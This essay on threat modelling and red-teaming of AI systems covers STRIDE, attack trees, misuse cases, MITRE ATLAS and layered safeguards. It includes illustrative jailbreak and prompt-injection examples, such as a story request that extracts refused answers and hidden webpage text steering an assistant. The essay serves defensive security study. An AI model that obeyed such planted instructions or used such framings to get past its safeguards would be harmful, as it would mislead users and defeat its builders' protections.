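# Anticipating Adversarial Users: Threat Modelling, Red-Teaming and Their Effect on the Design of AI Systems

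## Adversarial users, red teams and the parts of a defended AI system

Companies that build AI systems train them to refuse some requests. A general-purpose chatbot will usually decline to help with making a weapon or defrauding a pensioner, and a narrower product, such as a bank's customer assistant, will decline much more. Most users never run into these limits, but a few, called adversarial users, deliberately search for inputs that make a system act against its builder's intentions. Their motives range from idle curiosity to serious crime.

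Builders try to find a system's weaknesses before attackers do. They write a threat model, which describes who is likely to attack, what those people want and which routes are open to them. They then have a red team, made up of people or programs, attack the system with permission. They measure how often the attacks succeed, repair what they can, and decide whether the result is fit to release. Most of these methods come from computer security, which has dealt with hostile users since the 1960s. Some of them fit language models awkwardly, because a language model accepts any text as input and nobody can list in advance everything it might write back.

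### Accidental and adversarial failure

Ordinary product testing assumes that people use the product for its intended purpose and encounter its faults by chance. If they do, rare faults cause little damage, and it makes sense to fix the common ones first.

An example with invented figures shows how an adversary changes this reasoning. Suppose a chatbot answers ten million requests a day and gives a harmful answer to one in a million. A builder who tests it on 10,000 typical requests has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing even one failure. In daily use the fault appears about ten times a day, among people who did not want the harmful answer and may not notice it. But a user who sets out to find a failing request does not sample at random. She varies the wording, watches which versions come closer, and keeps trying. Once she has a wording that works every time, the one-in-a-million rate no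 longer applies to her, and she can send that request a thousand times in a morning or post it on a forum.

Fixing flaws also affects ordinary users and adversaries differently. Suppose a system's failures come from a hundred separate flaws, all equally common, and the builder fixes ninety-nine. Ordinary users who met ten failures a day now meet one every ten days. An adversary can still use the remaining flaw. She will probably take longer to find it, which has some value, but she can do as much with it as before. A low failure rate on typical requests is therefore very little evidence of how well the system resists her. The relevant evidence is how much effort a capable person, trying hard, needed to make the system fail, and how bad the failure was.

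The best-known image for this difference comes from mid-1990s work on cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages that let, for example, a cash machine and a bank identify each other. In *Programming Satan's Computer*, Anderson and Needham contrasted the everyday "Murphy's computer", where things go wrong by bad luck, with a network controlled by an opponent, which gives wrong answers at the worst possible moment. These protocols may have only two to five messages, yet experts still got them wrong. One published design had a disastrous flaw that went unnoticed for twelve years, and another, which Needham had co-designed, had one that went unnoticed for seventeen.

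Their simplest case is a bank fraud. A large British bank wanted its cash machines to work while its mainframes were busy overnight, so it stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip. The PIN was not linked to the account number, so a thief with a card-encoding machine put somebody else's account number on his own card, typed his own PIN, and took the other person's money. He then taught the method to other thieves. Honest customers could have used the machines indefinitely without exposing the fault, and the machines would have passed every routine test.

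The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (1999) argued in *Why Computers Are Insecure* that testing whether a product works does not show whether it is secure. A tester can make and receive calls on an encrypted phone, try to eavesdrop and fail, and still have no idea whether the phone is secure. Functional testing does sometimes uncover a security flaw by chance, so Schneier's claim that no amount of it ever can is too strong, but testers cannot count on it. He also warned that a security review of version 1.0 is of little use for judging version 1.1, which is a problem for companies that update their models every few months. In his *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, he added that the adversary makes things fail in the worst way at the worst time, "again and again".

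Accidental failures also matter. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) draw on the work of Microsoft's AI red team, which imitates harmless users as well as hostile ones. In one operation, its members posed as people in distress to see how a chatbot would respond. Bullwinkel and colleagues think the same harmful text is probably worse when it reaches someone who asked an innocent question than when it reaches someone who worked to get it. That seems right for offensive or upsetting content, but less so for instructions that help one person injure many others, because the person who asked for those on purpose is the greater worry.

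### The security mindset

Thinking up such attacks takes a habit of mind that many good engineers lack. Schneier (2008) illustrated it in *The Security Mindset* with an ant farm sold without ants. The buyer writes an address on a card from the box, and the company mails the ants there. Schneier's friend was surprised that anyone could get ants through the mail, while Schneier noticed that the company would send a tube of live ants to anyone he named.

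Schneier argued that engineers think about how to make things work, while security people think about how to make them fail. A student on a University of Washington course that tries to teach this habit gave a more practical example. She had collected her car from a dealership after a service by giving only her last name, and she asked who else could take a car by knowing its owner's last name. Schneier suspected that this way of thinking is far harder to teach than any technical subject, though he offered no evidence beyond his own impression.

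Several readers commenting on the essay objected, fairly, that good engineers think about failure all the time, as when they ask what would bring down a bridge. Another commenter, Pat Cahalan, replied that engineers mostly study failures with no intelligence behind them, such as a flood or a lightning strike, whereas security people study failures that somebody causes deliberately. This distinction seems right.

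*The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, a reply on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, addresses why anyone would care about misdirected ants. It argues that clever adversaries combine small oddities into something dangerous. For example, companies used to send email from invented addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they did not own. Somebody registered it and began receiving whatever bounced, including bank statements and information about military sites in Iraq. The senders could have worked out in advance which messages might go astray. They could also have avoided the oddity on principle, which protects even people who are not clever enough to foresee the harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe how they combined small oddities in an AI product into an attack. The first step only revealed some of the software's internal functions, and the last took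 private user data.

### Red teams and the tests that resemble them

A red team consists of people, or programs, that attack a system with its owner's permission and report what they find so that the owner can improve it. Criminals may use the same techniques, but without permission or a report to the owner. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines a red team similarly, as an authorised group that imitates a likely adversary's attack on an organisation and also shows what works for the defenders, the "blue team".

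The term "red teaming" has spread in AI. The 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, defined it as organised testing for weak points in an AI system, often with the developers' help, as quoted in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025). *What is Red Teaming?*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, also includes the search for harmful capabilities. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that people now use the term too broadly for clear debate. Three related activities are worth distinguishing from red teaming.

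Penetration testing is the practice most similar to red-teaming. A penetration tester tries to break into an agreed computer system, usually with the defenders' knowledge, and reports its technical vulnerabilities. A red team in the older security sense pursues a goal, such as obtaining a confidential file, by any method that works, including deceiving an employee over the phone, without warning the defenders. By that standard, a good deal of AI red-teaming is penetration testing, since the developer knows about it and often helps.

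A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a fixed way of scoring the answers. It makes models easy to compare, but it can only measure harms that its writers had already thought of. Red-teamers change their approach in response to what the system does, and they may find kinds of harm that nobody had anticipated. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat the two as complementary, since a red team's discoveries can be used to build later benchmarks.

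Capability evaluation measures what a model can do when it cooperates fully. Testers may use a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training, so that refusals do not hide its abilities. Red-teaming in the narrow sense tests whether an outsider can get at an ability that the builder has tried to block. A model that is easy to trick may have no dangerous abilities, and one that has them may be hard to trick, so neither result can replace the other. Practitioners often mix the two. The Frontier Model Forum's examples of red-teaming include a 2023 project in which biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours testing how much an Anthropic model could help someone cause biological harm, which was largely a question about capability.

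Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that AI red-teaming has become too narrow because it looks for flaws in finished models instead of questioning the whole project from the start, including whether the problem needs AI at all. Testing a finished product does come too late for that question, but someone still has to attack the product because adversarial users will.

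### From war games to language models

The colours come from military exercises. Majumdar and colleagues trace them to a table-top game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. In the Cold War the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US government, ran simulations in which red stood for the Soviet Union. In the Sigma war games of 1964, according to a Hoover Institution account, red stood for North Vietnam and the Viet Cong, and blue for the United States and South Vietnam. War on the Rocks, a defence-policy magazine, quotes the red team from an earlier game, in 1962, which meant to win "even though it might take years", while the blue side seemed to want only not to lose. The red team proved right, but the blue players kept trying to bomb North Vietnam into submission in game after game.

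Organizations began inviting attacks on their computers when many people started to share one machine over telephone lines. In the 1970s the US government and its contractors employed "tiger teams" to break into such systems, and the teams succeeded nearly every time. RAND analysts remarked that a penetrator seemed to develop "a diabolical frame of mind", a point Schneier made again decades later. The teams' successes also contributed to an argument that patching holes one by one would never make a weak design secure. By the 1980s the National Security Agency had its own red teams for classified systems.

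Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, at first mainly to look for conventional security holes and for ways to fool older machine-learning models. Red-teamers turned to generative AI around 2022. That year OpenAI brought in outside red-teamers for its image generator DALL-E 2 and, in August, began recruiting experts to attack GPT-4. The first studies of red-teaming language models date from the same period. Majumdar and colleagues recall that when ChatGPT appeared in November, few people in AI had heard of red-teaming unless they had a military or security background. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) cites a literature review that found AI red teams and cybersecurity red teams still mostly work apart, with separate conferences and tools.

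### The layers a request passes through

A safeguard is any measure against misuse, and a chatbot that runs on its maker's servers usually has several. Companies arrange them differently, but a request typically passes through them in roughly this order.

Access limits come first and determine who may send requests and to which model. The company may require an account and a payment card, cap the number of requests per hour, or reserve its riskiest functions for organisations it has checked. The request then goes to an input classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that blocks or flags it if it looks harmful. Classifiers sometimes miss harmful requests and sometimes block harmless ones, such as a nurse's question about a dangerous dose. Blocking a harmless request is called a false positive, and too many false positives drive honest users away.

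The next part is the model itself. In refusal training, developers show the model harmful requests and reward it for declining them. This gives the model a strong tendency to refuse but doesn't guarantee that it will, so it may refuse a request in one wording and answer it in another. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite theoretical work arguing that, for any output a model has some chance of producing, there is a long enough prompt that will elicit it. By this argument, training can make such a prompt harder to find but cannot eliminate it.

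An output classifier then checks the answer. It can catch requests that the first layer missed, because an attacker can disguise a question fairly freely but still needs an answer that is of some use.

The remaining layers work more slowly. Monitoring checks many requests together for patterns that no single request reveals, such as an account that has sent two hundred small variations on something the model refused. Account enforcement responds to these findings with a warning, a suspension or a ban. A ban mostly just delays the adversary, because a banned user can often open another account.

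Layers of defence help, but less than multiplying their failure rates would imply. If the model complied with one harmful request in ten, the output classifier missed one harmful answer in ten, and these failures were independent, one harmful request in a hundred would get past both. An adversary would succeed more often than this by looking for requests on which both fail.

A red-team result means little unless the reader knows which layers of defence were switched on. The Frontier Model Forum recounts that when Microsoft prepared Bing Chat, more than twenty specialists first attacked the GPT-4 model without any of Microsoft's safeguards. More than fifty then attacked the product with safeguards in place, and they found new risks even though they started from the first group's list. Anthropic's biosecurity experts worked through a special interface without the monitoring and enforcement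 that public users face. Some weaknesses lie outside all these layers. Bullwinkel's team got into one video-processing product through an outdated piece of ordinary software, and the fix was to update that component and isolate it from the network. If a company publishes a model for anyone to download, users can run it without the classifiers, the monitoring or an account. The only defence left is the model's training, and a skilled user can undo much of that too.

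### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. For example, a homework helper might be trained not to give the answer to a sum until the child has tried it. A child then asks for a bedtime story in which a teacher reads out the answers, and the helper writes it. The story serves the same purpose as a direct request for the answers, which the helper would have refused, but its training did not cover requests in that form.

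A prompt injection is a set of instructions that someone other than the user has hidden in content a model processes. For example, a restaurant might add a line to its website, in white letters on a white background, telling any AI system that reads the page to call its soup the best in town. A visitor who asks an assistant to compare local restaurants then gets a warm recommendation of the soup. The attack works because language models receive instructions and the content they read as one stream of text, and often fail to tell them apart. Usage of the term varies, and Bullwinkel and colleagues also apply it to a case in which the user wrote the hostile instructions on an image.

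The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually the victim in a prompt injection, where the attacker may never have opened an account. Several of the layers therefore protect much less against prompt injection. An input classifier that reads only the user's request won't detect the attack, because that request is innocent, and a ban would fall on the wrong person. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise builders to assume that a model that reads untrusted text may produce any output, and may reveal any private information in its context. A builder who accepts this has to decide what the model may read and do before asking how well it refuses.

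## Predicting who will attack and how

Microsoft first set down a method for writing threat models in an internal memo, *The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999). Kohnfelder and Garg asked every product team to look for threats while still designing the product. They also distinguished three terms that people tend to confuse. A threat is something harmful that could happen to the system, a vulnerability is the flaw that makes it possible, and an attack is what an intruder does to exploit the flaw.

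### From a vague aim to a requirement

Suppose an airline is building a website chatbot to answer questions about baggage, look up bookings and pay refunds. The managers have told the team to make it "resist misuse".

The team starts by listing what it has to protect, mainly the airline's money, reputation and passenger travel records. It then lists the people who might go after these things and notes each one's skill, money, time and access. These attributes vary independently, and the most dangerous person on the list may have no technical skill. A man looking for his former partner knows her full name, date of birth and email address, which is all that many companies ask for to confirm a customer's identity. A criminal gang abroad has far more money and skill but may not know any of those details.

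Next come the routes open to each attacker, and what each route requires of the design. Four entries might look like this:

| Attacker and aim | Means | Route | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prankster who wants an embarrassing screenshot | One evening, no money, tricks from a forum | Role-play that draws out abusive text | An output classifier blocks abusive text |
| Passenger who wants a refund he isn't owed | His own account, a real booking, patience | Persuading the chatbot that he qualifies | The payment software checks every refund against the booking record |
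| Gang that wants many such refunds | Thousands of dollars, weeks, stolen accounts | Finding one wording that works and repeating it | The payment software limits refunds to any one bank account |
| Man who wants to find his former partner | No skill, but knows her personal details | Posing as her and asking for her itinerary | The booking system releases an itinerary only after the passenger enters a code from her phone |

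Only the first requirement depends on judging what the chatbot writes. The other three leave the decision to ordinary software, which nobody can persuade. The idea is old. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) advised designers to check that every request is authorised and to refuse access unless there is a reason to grant it. A mistake in such a system usually locks out someone who should have access, and that person complains, whereas a mistake in a system that permits by default lets someone in, perhaps without anyone noticing.

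The team can now replace the requirement "resist misuse", which no test could contradict because it does not specify who is misusing the system, how, or with how much effort. A better requirement would be "A person with one ordinary account and a genuine booking, who knows how the system works and spends forty hours on it, cannot get a refund that the rules do not allow." If a tester gets one such refund within forty hours, the system has failed the requirement. The team also needs a second requirement, such as "the chatbot pays at least 99 per cent of valid refunds without human help", because a chatbot that never paid any refunds would meet the first.

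A test can show that a system fails a requirement like this, but not that it meets it. Saltzer and Schroeder called the prevention of all unauthorised use "a negative kind of requirement", which is hard to establish because the designer would have to show that she had anticipated every possible threat. If ten testers fail to get a refund, someone else might still succeed. Showing a failure takes more work for a general-purpose chatbot, because someone must first decide what counts as dangerous help and how to recognise it in an answer.

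### Data-flow diagrams and STRIDE

Listing possible attackers and their routes of attack takes imagination. In *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, Shostack (2008) reports that the advice to "think like an attacker" meant nothing to many of the company's engineers, who were reluctant to admit it. He suggests that security experts try thinking like a professional chef to understand the difficulty. Brainstorming sometimes worked for experts, but even they missed threats, and two sessions on the same product could produce different lists.

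Microsoft's replacement begins with a data-flow diagram. The engineers draw the people and outside systems that the product deals with, the programs that process data, the places that store it, and arrows for the data that moves between them. They add dotted lines, called trust boundaries, wherever data passes between parts with different levels of privilege. According to Microsoft's *Threat modeling once again*, the most common beginner's mistake is to draw the order in which the code runs instead of the flow of data, which is how threats arrive. On the airline's diagram, an arrow would run from a passenger's uploaded letter, across a trust boundary, into the language model. Drawing this arrow shows the route for a prompt injection, which an engineer who thinks of the upload as a convenience for passengers may never consider.

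The engineers then check the diagram for six kinds of threat, whose initials spell STRIDE. Microsoft's *STRIDE chart* (2007) pairs each kind with the security property it violates. The examples here apply to the airline.

| Threat | Property violated | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | A stranger poses as a passenger |
| Tampering | Integrity | Someone alters a booking |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | A passenger denies having taken a refund, and the airline has no log |
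| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | The chatbot shows one passenger another's itinerary |
| Denial of service | Availability | Someone swamps the chatbot with huge documents |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | A passenger gets the chatbot to use a function meant for staff |

Not every threat applies to every part of the diagram. Data in transit, for instance, is open to tampering, disclosure and denial of service, while a stored log is also open to repudiation, because an attacker may want to destroy the evidence. Going through the parts one by one gives people without security training a procedure they can follow and repeat, but it also produces long lists of threats. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE per Element* counts at least 18 for one tiny diagram and notes that most of them don't matter. According to Shostack, a typical diagram has between 10 and 150 elements.

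For each threat that matters, Shostack lists four responses in order of preference: redesigning the product to remove the threat, applying a standard defence, inventing a new defence (with caution), and accepting the risk. When a reviewer asked for evidence that Microsoft's approach was right, he replied that he claimed only that it was useful.

STRIDE suits the airline fairly well, because the airline has records and money to guard, but it suits a general-purpose chatbot less well. A man who asks such a chatbot to help him write a fraudulent letter to pensioners has logged in under his own name, altered no data and used only functions he was entitled to use. His victims do not appear on the diagram. An analyst could file his request under elevation of privilege, but that heading would not have helped her to think of it. STRIDE mainly covers attacks on a system, whereas much of the misuse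 of AI consists of using a system for harmful ends. Shostack warned that the list reflected the kinds of flaw for which Microsoft issues updates, and that other organisations might need a different one.

### Misuse cases and MITRE ATLAS

A misuse case is a short account of a user trying to do something that the builder wants to prevent. It adapts the use case, which software designers have long written to describe something a user does with the product, such as "a passenger changes her seat". A misuse case might read, "A man tells the chatbot that he is his former partner's travel agent and asks which flight she is on." The team then writes down the step at which the system should stop him. Misuse cases need no diagrams or security vocabulary, so a lawyer or a customer-service manager can write them, and each one needs little work to become a test script. However, the method includes no way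 to check whether the set is complete.

Teams can also learn from other people's experience by using ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government. ATLAS arranges attacks by tactic (what the attacker is trying to achieve at that stage) and technique (how they try to achieve it). The September 2025 version contained 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies, according to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025). In that version, MITRE also began to grade techniques by the evidence behind them, so readers can tell which have worked only in research.

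The ATLAS catalogue is growing quickly, largely because of agents, which are AI systems that take actions on their own. MITRE's *Secure AI v2 Release* (2026) credits one project with more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 new case studies. When MITRE researchers investigated OpenClaw, an open-source agent, they matched attackers' actions to ATLAS entries and looked for "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. Blocking one may stop several attacks at once. Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), a consultancy's assessment, recommends the catalogue mainly for its shared vocabulary. In the firm's experience, teams without a shared vocabulary overlook risks or treat them as boxes to tick.

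### Attack trees

None of these tools shows which threat to deal with first. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) proposed a way to work this out. The analyst writes the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it underneath, then breaks each of those down in turn. Branches meet at an "or" node if any one of them is enough, and at an "and" node if the attacker must complete them all. The analyst estimates the cost of each item at the bottom and works upwards, adding the costs at each "and" node and taking the lowest at each "or" node.

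Here is a tree for the gang that wants refunds from the airline, with invented costs:

- Get one refund that the airline doesn't owe (or): **$900**
  - Corrupt an employee (and): $3,500
    - Find one who is willing: $500
    - Pay the bribe: $3,000
  - Fool the chatbot (and): $900
    - Buy a stolen passenger account: $200
    - Pay someone to find a wording that works: $700

The gang will choose the chatbot, so achieving its goal costs $900. Suppose the airline's security department doubles the cost of corrupting an employee to $7,000, perhaps by requiring two signatures. The gang can still use the chatbot for $900, so the airline's spending gives it no protection against this gang. If the airline instead closes the chatbot route by having the payment software check every refund, the gang would have to pay $3,500 to bribe an employee, unless it moves to a less protected company. Raising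 the cost of the chatbot route to $5,000 would have the same effect, because the gang would switch to bribery at $3,500.

Schneier gives the example of a safe. The cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the owner pays that person more, so that the bribe rises to $80,000, the cheapest such attack still costs only $60,000, because Schneier presumes the burglar would hire thugs to threaten the person instead.

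Schneier also drew an attack tree for PGP, a program for encrypting email. It showed that hardly any sensible attacker would try to break the encryption, because it would be much easier to record the victim's typing or photograph the screen. Yet PGP's users argued about how long the encryption keys should be. Schneier compared a longer key to an enormous stake planted in the ground in the hope that the enemy runs into it. An AI company can make the same mistake if it spends a year training a model to refuse harmful requests while anyone with a stolen password can reach a version without that training.

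The costs in an attack tree depend on the attacker. Schneier notes that bored graduate students will not usually resort to blackmail, while organised criminals may accept the risk of prison. O'Reilly's *An Alternative*, a section of a book on server security, adds that the usual cost figures are for an attacker who hires other people to do the work. For someone who can do it himself, hours may be a better unit than dollars. The section recommends drawing a separate tree for each realistic type of attacker, which is quick once the first one exists.

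A single price for the goal is also misleading for attacks on language models, because wording that works can be reused. In the airline's tree, the gang spends $700 only once to find that wording. Each refund then requires a new account, which costs $200. If a refund is worth $500, the gang loses $400 on the first but is in profit from the third, and after ten it has spent $2,700 and taken $5,000. If someone posts the wording on a forum, other attackers can skip the search and pay only the $200. The builder should therefore estimate the cost of the hundredth success as well as the first. The limit on refunds to any one bank account is meant to make the later ones expensive.

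The weakest part of the method is its numerical estimates. For some defences they are easy to make. Saltzer and Schroeder calculated that there are 456,976 possible four-letter passwords, too many for someone to try by hand at a terminal, but a computer that tries a million a second would get through them in less than half a second. They also pointed out that most defences do not allow such a calculation, because the attacker gets in through a design error, and nobody can reliably say how long it will take to find one. Refusal training is a defence of this kind, so the airline's $700 is a guess until somebody tries to get past it.

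### Assuming that the attacker knows the design

The forty-hour requirement allowed the attacker to know how the system works, even though most attackers start out knowing very little. The reason goes back to 1883, when the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a military cipher in *La cryptographie militaire*. The second was that the system must not depend on secrecy and could fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Kerckhoffs used "system" to mean the tables, codebooks and machines, but not the key, which the correspondents could change whenever they liked. His argument held even without traitors, because a secret codebook carried by many people is at risk in every engagement that any of them takes part in.

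Saltzer and Schroeder applied the principle to computers. They argued that many reviewers can examine a design that doesn't have to be secret, and that keeping a design secret is unrealistic once the system is widely distributed. In *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, Petitcolas (2023) gives the modern form of the rule, which is that security must rest only on the choice of keys. More generally, he advises designers to keep secrets few and easy to replace.

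A language model fits this rule badly because its refusal training has no key in Kerckhoffs's sense. The code that the airline sends to a passenger's phone is such a key, since a stolen one is worthless a minute later. If attackers learn which wordings get past a model's refusal training, the builder can't simply reset it and must retrain the model or add another layer, which may take weeks. Attackers can also learn a good deal about the design by sending the system requests and studying the responses. Builders should therefore plan as though the attacker knew everything, even though they can't fully meet Kerckhoffs's standard.

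Secrecy still has some value. Saltzer and Schroeder list "ignorance" with contracts and barbed-wire fences among the things outside the computer that can provide part of the protection. If a chatbot gives the same bland refusal whichever layer blocked the request, an attacker needs more attempts to work out what stopped him, and each attempt is another chance for the monitoring system to detect him. Some officers in Kerckhoffs's day defended weak ciphers in a similar way, arguing that a wartime order matters for only three or four hours, so a cipher that takes that long to break is good enough. Kerckhoffs answered that some messages matter for longer, such as those from a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it, and that once the enemy has found the key he can read every later message at once. The second point applies to jailbreaks too, because secrecy delays the first success but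 does much less to prevent later ones.

A builder can find out how much a system relies on secrecy by testing it twice, once with attackers who know only what the public knows and once with attackers who have read the design documents. If the first group fails and the second gets in quickly, the system relies mostly on secrecy.

### Trying the methods on a working product

There is little evidence on how well any of this works for products that contain generative AI. Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, made a first attempt to gather some at a small or medium-sized company. Its product reads customers' emails and attached PDF files and writes market reports, using language models for part of the work. The researchers narrowed 337 candidate papers to eight and chose three methods designed for such systems. They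 then applied the methods themselves to the product's four AI-assisted processes.

They compared each method's findings with a list of the ten main security risks for applications built on language models, published by OWASP, a foundation that issues security guidance. One of the ten did not apply to this product. Of the other nine, the first method, which builds on STRIDE, turned up three, and the other two methods turned up four each.

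Unlike the other two methods, the STRIDE-based one did not identify prompt injection, which is first on OWASP's list and an obvious danger for a product that opens attachments from outside the company. None of the three led the researchers to risks from the company's suppliers, although it rents its language models from Microsoft. They also found no threats involving "excessive agency" (giving a model more power to act than is safe), leaks of the model's hidden instructions, careless handling of its output, or misinformation. In general, the methods were good at finding threats in a model's inputs but weak on what people and other software do with its outputs. The researchers did not test plain STRIDE, so their remark that it is insufficient for such systems rests on other work. They cite an earlier study of STRIDE on conventional software, which found it fairly slow and prone to missing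 threats.

Seven members of the company's development team then read a report on the results and rated the methods. They preferred ThreatFinderAI, the only one that comes with a software tool, on all seven survey questions. One wrote about data leaking through cloud services, "we wouldn't have caught that on our own". Another wanted templates and a link to the team's ticketing system. Shostack had similarly recommended 18 years earlier that threats be recorded as bugs, because developers already know how to handle those.

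This evidence is slight, as Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues acknowledge. They studied one product, and the seven developers rated methods they had only read about. The scoring was also limited because it compared each method's findings with OWASP's list of known risks, so a threat that OWASP had missed would have earned no credit.

### Biological and cyber misuse

The largest AI developers have a harder version of the problem because they must plan for attacks that nobody has yet carried out, with models they have not yet built. Many of them publish a frontier AI framework, a document on how they will handle the most severe risks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, surveyed these documents in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). It describes two starting points for the threat models behind them and recommends using both. Analysts can begin with a catastrophe,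 such as the use of a biological weapon, and work back to how a model might have helped. They can also begin with something a model does well and ask who could misuse it.

Analysts try to map a path from the model to the harm. They consult specialists, study how comparable technologies turned out, and run tabletop exercises in which participants talk through an attack. They specify who the attacker is, because the threat depends on what that person can already do. The worry might be that a model helps someone with little training make a known chemical weapon, or helps an expert develop a new biological one. The analysts then look for the steps at which such a person would otherwise get stuck, so that they can assess uplift, the help a model gives beyond what other available tools provide. A model provides little uplift if it explains something the attacker could have found in a textbook,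 but a great deal if it gets the attacker past the step where most people fail.

Analysts have more history to draw on for cyberattacks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) recommends breaking an attack into a "kill chain", the sequence of steps an attacker must complete, and looking for the bottlenecks where AI would help most. It suggests studying disasters such as the Morris Worm of 1988 and NotPetya, destructive malware that spread worldwide in 2017. The finished scenario specifies the attacker, the weakness, the technique, the stage of the attack and the likely damage, and can then serve as a test case for the safeguards.

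Some of the thresholds that companies derive from this work are easier to test than others. In the Forum's February 2026 list, one of Meta's was the fully automated takeover of a corporate network with up-to-date software and good login security. Testers can build such a network and see whether the model takes it over. Amazon's specified the attacker (a moderately skilled person with perhaps an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking) and the task (finding and exploiting valuable new vulnerabilities), but not how much help would count as "material". Google DeepMind's referred to "sufficient uplift" for severe additional harm, which leaves nearly everything to the tester's judgement. The Forum concedes that its members have not agreed on what "significant" help means.

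It also reports that the frameworks concentrate on unskilled attackers and generally set no thresholds for highly skilled, well-funded groups. The reasoning is that experts gain less from a chatbot. That is plausible, but experts also start much closer to causing a disaster and may need only a little help. How to count a small benefit to each of many thousands of novices is also unsettled. These questions matter because a company's case for releasing a model rests partly on its threat model. Most of these areas lack past failure rates like those available for parts of a nuclear power station, so the estimates come largely from expert opinion.

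### Attacks that nobody thought of

A threat model covers only the attacks that somebody thought of. Schneier advises analysts to give an attack tree to another person to add branches, and to repeat this over several months if necessary, but he still warns that "there's always the chance that you forgot about an attack". If the airline's team had never thought of the chatbot route, they would have calculated the cost of achieving the goal as $3,500, and nothing in the calculation would have shown that a route was missing.

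Catalogues and categories help a team draw on the experience of outsiders, but most of that experience comes from attacks already carried out or tried in a laboratory. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to revise their threat models whenever new incidents or research appear. These revisions keep threat models up to date with known attacks but do little to help developers anticipate the first use of a new one.

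Refusing by default protects against some attacks that nobody foresaw. The airline's payment software pays only when the booking record supports a refund, so it will reject a trick that no one on the team has imagined. The builder of a general-purpose chatbot can't make it refuse by default, because she wants it to respond to almost anything and can only try to describe the exceptions. To find the exceptions she has missed, she needs other people to attack the system, and they will do this better if she doesn't limit them to her list.

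## Organising people to attack the system

The organisers of a red-teaming exercise largely determine what it can find by choosing who takes part, how long they have and what information they get. Suppose the airline invites people to attack its refund chatbot before launch. Twenty call-centre workers with an afternoon each would probably catch it paying refunds it shouldn't, because they know which claims passengers try. Two security specialists with a fortnight and the design documents might ignore refunds and discover that the booking system still accepts yesterday's phone codes. Both groups could truthfully report that they had red-teamed the chatbot, but neither would have found what the other did.

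### Scope and timing

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* describes how the company plans exercises with outside testers. Staff first choose the areas to test, using a threat model, early results on what the new model can do, and past problems with similar products. For each area, they try to state who might be harmed, how, and by whom or what. The areas vary by product. For GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to subjects such as the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own. For the image generator DALL-E 3, it was more concerned with misleading and biased pictures. The outside testers can then add areas the staff missed.

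Deciding when to run a red-team exercise involves a compromise. An early exercise leaves the builder time to change the design, but OpenAI warns that the results may be out of date by launch because the finished model has new abilities or safeguards. A late exercise tests something close to what the public will get, but fixing a serious flaw at that point means either a delay or a hurried patch. Microsoft dealt with this on Bing Chat by testing every week during development. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the testers attacked that week's most important features and reported their findings to the people who measured and fixed the problems. New risks could then become priorities for the following week.

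### Recruiting and paying testers

OpenAI recruited 41 researchers and professionals to test GPT-4, from fields that included chemistry, nuclear risk, law, education and healthcare. Such people know which questions matter and whether an answer is right. A chemist can see that a set of instructions would fail at the second step, even if it sounds convincing to a layperson. But a chemist may not know how to get past a refusal, so Anthropic taught the biologists in its 2023 biosecurity project to jailbreak the model. Security specialists may be able to get an answer out of a model but not to judge it.

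Ordinary users are useful because they bring habits and ways of speaking that specialists lack. OpenAI considers testers' age, gender, education, location and languages as well as their professions. It also argues that outsiders make the results more credible because they have less of a stake in them. This is partly true, but a company that chooses the testers, pays them and writes their instructions still has a good deal of influence. A company's own employees can start sooner and test things it does not want outsiders to see.

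The method of payment affects what testers do. Paying per completed task rewards speed, so testers have a reason to repeat whatever is quick. Paying by the hour removes that pressure, but also some of the incentive to persist. Prizes attract skilled attackers and cost nothing when an attack fails, but a tester may avoid the hardest target because a week's work on it could earn her nothing. Prizes can also draw large crowds. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, a podcast interview with Matt Fredrikson of the security company Gray Swan, reports that more than 15,000 people have competed for money in the firm's online arena.

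### An early study with 324 crowdworkers

Anthropic ran the best-known early large-scale experiment. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, asked 324 people in the United States to talk to an AI assistant and make it "behave badly". Nearly all came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money. The participants made 38,961 attacks. Paying the crowdworkers cost at least $60,000, or a little over $1.50 per attack.

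The testers chose their own topics. At each turn the assistant offered two replies and the tester picked the more harmful one, which gave her two chances per turn to catch a bad reply. Her choices also trained a scoring model to predict which replies people would find less harmful. At the end of each conversation she rated her success from 0 to 4. On average, testers reported success in about 35 per cent of attacks.

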